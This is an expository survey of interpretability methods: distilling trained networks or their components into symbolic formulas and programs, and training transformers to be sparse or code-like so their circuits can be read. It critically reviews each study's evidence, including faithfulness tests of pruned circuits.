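Equation learners and KANs restrict a network before it learns. Symbolic distillation starts from a network that someone has already trained and fits formulas to the inputs and outputs of the whole network or one of its components. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a component, run the network on sample data, and record the component's inputs and outputs.
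2. Search for formulas that predict each output from the inputs, for example with PySR.
3. Pick one formula for each output from the Pareto front.
4. Put the formulas in the component's place.
5. Measure how much worse the network's predictions become.

The recorded data contain no measurement noise, and researchers can generate as much as they like. But symbolic regression can handle only a few inputs, while a layer of a language model can have thousands.

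### Why the network needs a bottleneck

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles that attract or repel one another. Each network has two learned parts, a message function and a node function. The message function takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers, called the message. The network adds up all the messages that a particle receives, and the node function turns the total into an acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a particle add up and the total divided by its mass is its acceleration. However, the training data contain only accelerations, not forces.

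In the standard version, each message had 100 numbers. A "bottleneck" version cut this to two for particles in a plane and three for particles in space. Cranmer and colleagues checked how well a weighted sum of the true force components matched the messages. R² was between 0.95 and 1 with the bottleneck and below 0.04 in the standard version. An L1 penalty on messages of 100 numbers worked nearly as well as the bottleneck for springs and gravity-like forces, but failed for electric charges.

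The bottleneck works because of the addition. Suppose for simplicity that all masses are 1, and let N(m) be the node function's output for a total message m. If one neighbour sends m₁ and another sends m₂, the accelerations they cause must add up:

N(m₁ + m₂) = N(m₁) + N(m₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear. If the message has as many numbers as the force, and N loses no information, we can invert N, so the message must be a linear transformation of the force. This doesn't follow if the message has more numbers than the force. For example, two numbers in a message can split a one-dimensional force f into f + h and −h, where h is any function of the two particles, so neither number has to equal the force. Two units of a KAN can split a function between them in the same way.

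For springs in a plane, the search returned this formula for one of the message's numbers:

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles in each direction and r is the total distance. This is very nearly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a slanted axis.

Splitting the network into parts also makes the search feasible. Suppose the true law has the form z = f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), and we would have to try a billion formulas to find f and a billion to find g. If we had only z and the x's, we would need to try all 10¹⁸ pairs of formulas. If a trained network has separate parts for f and g, we can record each part's inputs and outputs and search for the two formulas separately, which takes two billion attempts. At a million attempts per second, that is 33 minutes instead of about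 32,000 years.

### Which part does what?

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) present a software package that carries out these steps for any component of a network written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They repeated the particle experiments with four forces and two message numbers for each force, eight in total. The search found the right form for all eight with the bottleneck but for only four with the standard network, although the two networks predicted accelerations about equally well. A third version, which started with 100 numbers and gradually removed those that varied least, also gave the right form for all eight, apart from small slips such as an extra constant.

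The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces left out the mass of the particle receiving the message. The force depends on this mass, but the acceleration doesn't, because dividing the force by the mass cancels it. The message function had therefore learned accelerations, and the node function only needed to output their sum. The network could instead have computed forces first and divided by the mass afterwards. Both mechanisms give the same output, but distillation could distinguish them because it used values recorded inside the network.

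A designer can also decide in advance what each part of a network will learn. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) build a network for machines in which one part learns the masses and the potential energy and another learns friction. In some earlier designs, the friction part could also learn forces such as gravity. In this network, the friction part multiplies a learned matrix by the velocity, so its output is zero when the machine is at rest. The potential energy alone must then account for the force needed to hold a robot arm still, so measuring that force in every position determines the potential energy up to a constant. They distilled the parts into formulas using a method based on SINDy, and report that the formulas for an industrial robot with six joints remained accurate and were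 faster to compute.

### Formulas that predict better than their network

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they trained a graph network on 215,854 simulated halos to predict the density of matter around a halo from the masses, positions and velocities of the halos nearby. Only one number in the network's messages carried much information, and distillation gave a formula in which each neighbour contributes according to its mass and distance. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

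They then repeated the whole procedure without the densest 20% of the halos, and the search found a formula of the same form. On the training halos, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

This is useful for cosmology, but it also means that the formula does not describe what the network does with dense halos, since it does not make the same errors. Researchers studying the world should prefer the formula that best predicts new observations, but an auditor trying to understand the network needs one that reproduces its mistakes.

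Tan and colleagues observed something similar with the Lorenz system. They randomly mixed its three coordinates into ten measurements and trained a network to predict how fast the measurements change. A linear encoder reduced the ten measurements to three numbers, a small network predicted how fast these three change, and a decoder converted the result into rates for the ten measurements. They then distilled the small network into three equations. On unseen data from the same trajectory, the equations had nearly twice the network's squared error, though both errors were tiny compared with the variation in the data. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, the equations were much more accurate than the network.

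The equations don't look like Lorenz's, partly because the encoder's variables can be any three independent mixtures of the original coordinates. If two of them were u = x + y and v = x − y, for example, the term xy would become (u² − v²)/4. Tan and colleagues attribute the differences to these arbitrary coordinates and to the network's own errors.

We can partly separate the two causes. The Lorenz equations contain no terms above second degree, and a linear change of coordinates cannot create any. But two of the three distilled equations contain third-degree terms, such as a multiple of x₁x₂². These terms must come from errors in the network or in the search. Repeating the search with only terms up to second degree would show whether fitting the data requires the third-degree terms.

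In another experiment, the researchers already knew the law. Tan and colleagues trained a network on ten measurements of the temperature along a rod, adding a penalty for violating the heat equation. They then used 5,000 of the network's predictions as data for PySR, which returned

sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t).

The exact solution is sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t). The method also recovered the form of the solutions for a wave and a damped oscillator. But the researchers supplied the equations being solved, so these results are not evidence that distillation can discover equations.

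### Arithmetic in a language model

Tan and colleagues also treated a whole language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as a function from numbers to numbers. They had it add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the 1s in a six-digit binary string, then fitted formulas to its answers.

The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's score selected a different one each time. For the product of x₀ and x₁, it selected

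x₁ · (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

Tan and colleagues interpret such added terms as systematic errors by the model. In this formula, the added term looks more like a fit to one or two wrong answers. For nearly all three-digit values of x₀, the fraction is well below 1 and hardly affects the product. But when x₀ is 223 or 933, its sine is about 0.053, which makes the denominator almost zero and, with the constants as printed, puts the fraction in the hundreds or thousands. One badly wrong answer can account for most of the squared error, so a term that fits it can greatly improve the score even if it has nothing to do with how Llama multiplies.

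The selected formula for temperature probably contains a misprint, because it converts 30 °C to about 32 °F instead of 86 °F. Anyone using distillation to find a model's errors would do better to take the correct formula from the front and examine the model's answers that deviate from it.

### Replacing layers of a language model

In its most ambitious test, *SymTorch* replaces parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP block that takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. This is far too many for symbolic regression, so Tan and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They kept 32 components of the input and 8 of the output, and fitted one formula to each output component.

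They measured the damage by perplexity, which shows how uncertain the model is about the next token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79 on the test text. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they changed the MLP blocks, starting with those that had caused the least damage when replaced individually. "Compression only" means the original block still runs, but with its inputs and outputs reduced to the same components.

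| Blocks changed | Formulas | Compression only | Blocks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

For one block, compression alone does as much damage as the formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression to a few components, rather than the use of formulas, is the main limit on quality. This is true of most layers, but in the second layer, compression alone raised perplexity on the validation text by 4.8, while compression with formulas raised it by 1,982.

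When several blocks are changed, the formulas do less damage than compression alone, possibly because PySR fitted them to the blocks' normal outputs, so they can partly make up for the missing information. In the compression-only test, the original blocks receive simplified inputs unlike those they received in training.

Removing one block raises perplexity by 0.565, and the formulas prevent only about a fifth of that increase.

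Replacing four blocks made the model 9.8% faster. In Tan and colleagues' results, the versions with one to four replaced blocks are on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. They report that the versions with five to seven are on it too, but in their own results Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity as the version with five and is faster, and it beats the versions with six and seven on both measures.

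The formulas explain very little. Each principal component is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, so relating the eight formulas to the rest of the model also requires 40 lists of 1,536 weights, or 61,440 numbers. Nobody has shown that any of the components stands for something recognisable, so we can't yet say what a term such as the sine of component 5 means. The coordinates are also arbitrary, as in the Lorenz experiment, because we could rotate the 32 input directions without losing information and get different formulas.

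When a component is too complicated for one formula, Tan and colleagues suggest fitting a formula only to the network's behaviour near a chosen input. Their package does this with SLIME, an extension of the popular method LIME, which fits a weighted sum instead. On eight tabular data sets, SLIME generally matched the networks more closely than LIME did. But on the two data sets with numerical outcomes, house prices and the strength of concrete, SLIME's R² was negative at four of the ten inputs tested, which means a constant would have matched the network better than the formula at those inputs.

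### Five samples, five laws of gravity

A distilled formula may also fail to hold from one dataset to the next. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on ten million sequences of simulated planetary positions. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and used PySR to fit a formula to its predictions, using the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r.

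In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². For five samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, and PySR found Newton's law every time.

The check shows that the search can find the law when a model's predictions follow it, so the transformer's force predictions did not follow it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas themselves are less reliable, because three of the five don't contain the distance and cos(cos(2.19m₁)) can only vary between 0.54 and 1. It seems more likely that no short formula described the predictions well and that PySR returned whichever formula fitted each sample slightly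 better than the others.

Distillation has recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a different kind of network. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), researchers trained a graph network on thirty years of the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to find a formula equivalent to the law. Vafa and colleagues point out that this network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

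A transformer may need much less help than that. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. That encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only about 0.86, and without accurate positions the transformer could hardly compute distances or forces.

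Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the transformer could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²,

so two positions are enough if the transformer can work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues report that transformers restricted to the most recent positions developed internal representations of the force. Those with a long history instead fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, as Kepler might have done.

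### Choosing formulas by what they are for

These searches all looked for formulas whose outputs are close to the network's. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (Fernandez and Li, 2026) found that this can be the wrong goal, using a psychological model of quick decisions. In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. Four parameters describe a person: how fast the evidence builds up, how far apart the boundaries are, where the process starts, and how much time is spent on other things, such as pressing the button.

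Psychologists estimate the parameters from the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed choices and response times are for given parameter values. More realistic models often have no usable formula for the likelihood, so researchers train a network to approximate it. Fernandez and Li distilled such a network for the simple model into formulas, which they could compare with the exact likelihood.

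Parameter estimates depend on where the likelihood peaks. Suppose the true log-likelihood is −0.01(θ − 1)² and a formula gives −0.01(θ − 3)². For θ between 0 and 4, the two differ by at most 0.08, so the formula's squared error is very small. But the formula gives a best estimate of 3 instead of 1.

Fernandez and Li therefore rewarded formulas that recovered the parameters of simulated people during the search. A formula passed if, for each of the four parameters, its estimates correlated above 0.5 with the true values and fewer than half were stuck at the edge of the allowed range. With squared error alone, 1.2% of formulas passed. Adding the reward raised the share to 19.5%, but it fell to 2.1% when the reward was ten times as strong.

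They collected 3,371 formulas from all their searches, of which 276 passed, and ranked these by how well each recovered its worst parameter. They highlight the second-ranked formula because it is much shorter than the first (25 nodes instead of 44). On 90 new simulated people, its lowest correlation was 0.90. Its squared error relative to the network was about twice the median for the collection, so a search for the formula closest to the network could easily have rejected it. The formula also resembles a known approximation to the exact likelihood, which makes it easier to interpret.

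For a million decisions, the formula takes about half a millisecond to compute, while the exact likelihood takes 315 milliseconds. This speed is a reason to distil a network into a formula even if nobody wants to read it. The 276 formulas resemble a Rashomon set, but one defined by success at a task instead of closeness to the data. Fernandez and Li suggest studying them together to find out which parts of a formula make the recovery possible.

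### From recurrent networks to programs

Some networks compute step by step, and a program describes them better than a single formula does. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item. *Opening the AI Black Box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs.

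Take a network that reads binary digits and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd. After training, its hidden states may form two tight clusters, one for even and one for odd. We can label the clusters 0 and 1 and record how each digit changes the label:

| Current state | Digit | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This table is a finite-state machine, and a search over logical formulas identifies its rule as XOR. For tasks with numbers, MIPS searches for integer formulas. It produced correct programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30.

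MIPS uses the network's hidden states, so its programs reveal more about the network's mechanism than a formula fitted only to its answers would. For a task like this one, the smallest possible machine is provably unique apart from the labels of its states. But a trained network can have more clusters than it needs, and the table doesn't show how the weights compute XOR at each step.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

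A formula fitted to a whole network's answers describes its behaviour but not how it computes those answers. The transformers studied by Liu and colleagues could predict the same orbit by fitting an ellipse or by computing a force, and the formula for the predicted positions would be the same either way. Similarly, x₀x₁ describes most of Llama's multiplications, but Llama may not multiply the way a calculator does. Vafa and colleagues cite research that found language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rules that each work for some inputs.

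Distilling a component reveals more, because it shows what that part contributes to the rest of the network. In the particle experiments, for example, the missing mass showed that the messages carried accelerations rather than forces. If replacing the component with the formula does little damage, the rest of the network uses little else from the component, at least for the inputs tested. We still don't know how the component produces its output. The message function had three hidden layers of 300 units, and knowing that its output is m₂/r² times a direction doesn't tell us which units compute the distance, or whether any unit does.

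The replacement test provides weaker evidence if researchers then retrain the rest of the network, as SymTorch allows. The retrained parts can learn to compensate for a formula that described the original component wrongly, so good predictions afterwards would not show that the formula was right.

The new network, however, does compute the formula. If people use it in place of the original, the explanation of the replaced part is true by construction, as it would be in an equation learner. Replacing every learned part of the dark matter network gives a model that consists entirely of known operators. In the version of Qwen with seven replaced blocks, the formulas take their inputs from ordinary network components, which still include 21 MLP blocks and all the attention heads.

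## Can a language model be trained to be sparse enough to read?

Replacing layers of Qwen with formulas left most of the model as hard to read as before. Researchers can instead restrict a language model during training, by limiting either the operations its parts may perform, as in an equation learner, or the number of connections between the parts.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the token's residual stream, and each number in it is a channel. Every layer adds to the residual stream in two steps:

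x → x + attention(x)
x → x + MLP(x)

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the current token's residual stream. The MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

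In an ordinary transformer, every head and neuron can read from and write to every channel, so many of them use the same channels for different purposes. This makes it hard to follow any one piece of information through the model.

### Transformers that turn into code

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) built on RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. A compiler could already turn RASP programs into transformer weights, but there was no clear way to turn an arbitrary transformer back into a program. They therefore restricted the model's operations by allowing only weights that can be translated into code.

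In a Transformer Program, the residual stream consists of separate named variables, such as the token and its position. Each attention head or MLP reads a few variables and writes its result to a new one. An attention head has a table that gives one matching key for every possible query. Some heads copy a value from the nearest position that matches, and others count the matches. The MLPs are lookup tables.

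One test task is to continue sequences such as "a1b2b2a". The right answer is 1, the number that followed the earlier "a". The trained program uses two heads. The first copies each token to the position after it, so that the position of the 1 also holds "a". At the final "a", the second head attends to a position that holds a copied "a" and returns the token there, which is 1. The program got every held-out example right.

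Gradient descent can't gradually change which variable a head reads. Training therefore starts with weighted mixtures of the options and slowly shifts the weight in each mixture onto one option, much as Symbolic-KAN does with its operators. A converter then turns the trained model into Python code that computes the same function.

On seven tasks with short sequences, such as sorting and reversing, five programs got more than 99% of tokens right. The worst, which had to rank tokens by how often they occur, got 75.7%. The programs were much less accurate with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Ordinary transformers also became less accurate, but in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points ahead of the programs.

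Friedman and colleagues also tested a Transformer Program on a language task, which was to find the names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. It had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for an ordinary small transformer and 66.2 for a rule that gives each word its most common label.

For many of the tasks where training failed, Friedman and colleagues could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand. They conclude that the main problem is optimisation, meaning that training fails to find solutions the restricted model can express.

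### What the code reveals

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks and used a stricter measure. The earlier figures count correct tokens, so an answer with one wrong token still earns most of the credit. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right. These are some of their best models before they improved the training data:

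| Task | Correct tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Rank values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers of one or two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, with letters marking the digits | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Using a logic solver, Lee and colleagues found that the counting program, despite its perfect score, returns 6 instead of 7 when given seven copies of the number 4. The cause is visible in the code. The program counts the 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers ends at 6 because no training example required a 7. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, all five got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

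The ranking program was harder to understand. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], it should have returned [4, 3, 1] but returned [4, 4, 1]. The program chooses the value with the highest total score. For second place, most of its parts together gave 3 a score of 15.89 and 4 a score of 15.80, which would have correctly ranked 3 second. One head had correctly counted four 4s, but the weights attached to this count lowered the score of 3 by 8.58 and the score of 4 by only 1.45.

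This explains one mistake, but Lee and colleagues did not recover the full algorithm of the program, which has over 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components. As with long formulas, knowing every operator lets a reader check each step but doesn't make the whole program easy to understand.

Forcing every mixture into a single choice also reduces accuracy. Partway through training, one addition model got 90.5% of answers right with mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2% right. On another task, all five models exceeded 99.8% accuracy with mixtures, but only one of the finished programs was perfect on the test sample.

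The solver can prove that a program is correct only for short inputs. For one task, it took about 100 minutes to check every input of length seven and had not finished length eight after eight hours. Lee and colleagues could still run the program on every input of length eight, but this becomes impractical as inputs get longer.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections in transformers similar to GPT-2 by requiring most weights to be zero, and trained them on Python code. Each neuron still computes an ordinary activation function of a weighted sum, so nobody chooses in advance what it does. The hope is that a neuron with only a few connections will be simple enough to interpret.

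Many researchers think that dense models represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which they call superposition. A model with few connections can't spread its concepts so widely, so it should be easier to read.

Each training step has two parts:

1. Adjust all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

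The share of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Unlike SINDy, which never restores a deleted term, this method lets a zeroed weight become nonzero again, because the next training step updates it too. Gao and colleagues also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network.

To measure how readable the models are, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it must choose ".add" or "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of residual channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The researchers froze every node outside the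 circuit at its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86% each time.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply. The circuits were therefore necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

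### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The clearest circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The first MLP fills two channels. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. The query is positive and nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the current token.
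3. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The two MLP channels and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which are in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find the circuit without first choosing the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head produces two closing brackets if the average exceeds a threshold.

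This method can fail on longer inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, so the model closes one bracket. Two among ten give 0.2, so it closes two. But two among twenty give only 0.1, so the model closes one bracket when it should close two.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full sparse model, which often failed to close the second bracket of long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The sparse model also made the opposite mistake when a comment before a simple list contained an unmatched opening bracket. These predictions are better evidence than a low loss on the original task because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

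However, these examples are not typical. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the attention channels and neurons left out of the description have another 1,217. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

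### The cost of sparse training

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, while scattered nonzero weights mostly require a slower method. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion of any other kind.

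Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized language model, has 27 billion parameters. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones, and suggest building a series of readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020.

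### From sparse models back to dense ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention step and each MLP. In part of the training, one model runs up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the other model continues from there. The final predictions should match the dense model's.

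Researchers can then change a readable channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. In a string that began with a double quotation mark, Gao and colleagues set the quote-type channel to its value for a single mark. Carrying this change over to the dense model steeply raised its probability of closing the string with a single mark. A similar experiment with the endings of "while True" and "return True" had a weaker effect.

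Both experiments used four-layer models. They suggest that the bridge found where the dense model represents the type of quotation mark, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit, because it could also carry this information along other routes.

Deleting weights from a finished model would take less computation than training a sparse one, but may not make the model easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned vision transformers, which classify images, and compared their circuits with circuits from the original model that were equally accurate at reproducing model behavior. In the four pruned versions of the main model, the circuits included a slightly larger share of the nodes, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Apparently, the remaining weights can still compute in a tangled way if the model wasn't trained to be sparse.

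### Splitting a dense matrix into sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite a trained model's weights instead of deleting them. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices,

W ≈ AB.

This puts a set of intermediate units between the inputs and outputs. Column i of A lists the channels that unit i reads, and row i of B lists the channels it writes to. If four outputs each equal the sum of the same four inputs, W has 16 nonzero weights, but a single intermediate unit can compute the same outputs with eight connections, four in and four out.

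The method limits the number of nonzero entries in A and B and looks for values that reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. Yan and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time and compared the method with others that train a separate, more readable substitute for part of the model. At the same level of accuracy, their method used less than 1% as much data and generally gave circuits with fewer connections. This held for GPT-2 and several Qwen models, including Qwen3.5-27B, where they tested one matrix.

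They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2. The errors accumulated, and the model's loss was 3.90, a perplexity of about 49. Fine-tuning the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, a perplexity of about 31. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same 26.8 million nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. Its training used 2.9 billion tokens of text, compared with 20.6 million for the decomposition and fine-tuning together.

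This saves training for anyone who already has a dense model, but the 20.6 million tokens don't include GPT-2's original training. The restriction is also much milder than in the sparsest OpenAI models, since about a third of the weights are nonzero instead of one in a thousand. Fine-tuning trained the model to predict the text well, not to agree with GPT-2, so the finished model may use different mechanisms from the ones the researchers wanted to study.

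On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two sparse models were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse hardly hurt performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary. The circuits from the decomposition were necessary on all four tasks.

A factorisation also has rivals. For any invertible matrix R,

AB = (AR)(R⁻¹B),

so the same W has infinitely many exact factorisations with different intermediate units. Most of them are dense. When Yan and colleagues tried two exact dense factorisations, the circuits needed more connections than with sparse factors. Sparsity therefore made the circuits smaller, but this doesn't establish that only one sparse factorisation fits W about equally well.

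Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units for a task that involves comparing years, and labelled four of them as responding to numbers, quantities or measurements. But the effects of some units depended on one another, so describing each unit separately can miss part of the computation.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

A circuit is faithful if it performs a task the same way the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and repeated the OpenAI experiments with three English tasks. The circuits were again usually smaller than those in a dense model and looked interpretable, but several tests gave reason to doubt that they were faithful.

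In sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he", the model should choose "he" or "she" to match the name. As a test, Drori searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task instead, producing "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet a circuit of about 30 nodes followed it with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for the real task needed about 10 nodes.

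Deleting some nodes and keeping others can create behaviour that the complete model doesn't have. Suppose one node adds 3 to the score of "is" after a male name and another subtracts 3. The two cancel in the complete model. If we delete only the second, the remaining circuit favours "is" after a male name.

Drori also compared nodes before and after pruning. In the complete model, one attention head finds the name by attending to it. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and gets the right answer only because the remaining value channels are nearly inactive except at names. Another node responds to male names in the complete model but to female names in the circuit.

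The most informative test used sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so there were two rules that worked:

| Sentence | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo …, Mia urged | him | him | him |
| Mia …, Leo urged | her | her | her |
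| Mia …, Rita urged | her | him | her |

Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, many of the circuits from those runs gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, as the second rule would. The complete model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have relied on that rule alone. This is another example of the problem of rival functions. Including some same-gender sentences in the pruning data would have exposed the wrong rule.

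These results don't carry over directly to the circuits for quotes and brackets, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. Drori's criticism also concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful.

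Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Under this test, swapping two activations that supposedly have the same meaning shouldn't change the result. Replacing a supposedly irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes, instead of only its average, shouldn't change the result either. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because random values disturb the circuit while a fixed average does not.

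### Does a smaller circuit have fewer rivals?

None of these studies counts how many different circuits in a sparse language model could perform the same task, although researchers have done this for small networks that compute XOR. The closest evidence is from Drori's 77 successful runs. Their circuits behaved very differently on new sentences, but this doesn't show how many distinct mechanisms there were.

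Even for the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues could have given at least one other description. An attention head in the next layer does essentially the same job as the head that averages the brackets. They left this second head out, mostly for simplicity, and scaled up the first head's output to compensate.

A sparse model may well have fewer alternative circuits for a task than a dense one, because information has fewer connections to travel along. But sparse models are also wide, and adding units greatly increased the number of circuits in small dense networks. One could start to estimate how many there are by comparing repeated searches. Gao and colleagues already run the pruning 256 times for each task and model while tuning its settings, so they could check how many of the successful circuits share the same nodes and behave alike on new inputs.

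### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a circuit. They set one weight to zero and record where in a text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

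To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the rule applies. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply. If the rule is good, this should lower the loss very little, for example from 2.10 to 2.09.

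A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect in the first test and leaves at most 25% for the second. It also has to apply to no more than half of the text. The researchers then repeat the tests on ten new samples of text. The table gives the share of nonzero MLP weights with a rule that passed reliably:

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
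| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 0.4% |

These figures don't match the paper's abstract, which gives a higher range of 12 to 31% for sparse models. Changing the language model that writes the rules moved the less strict pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

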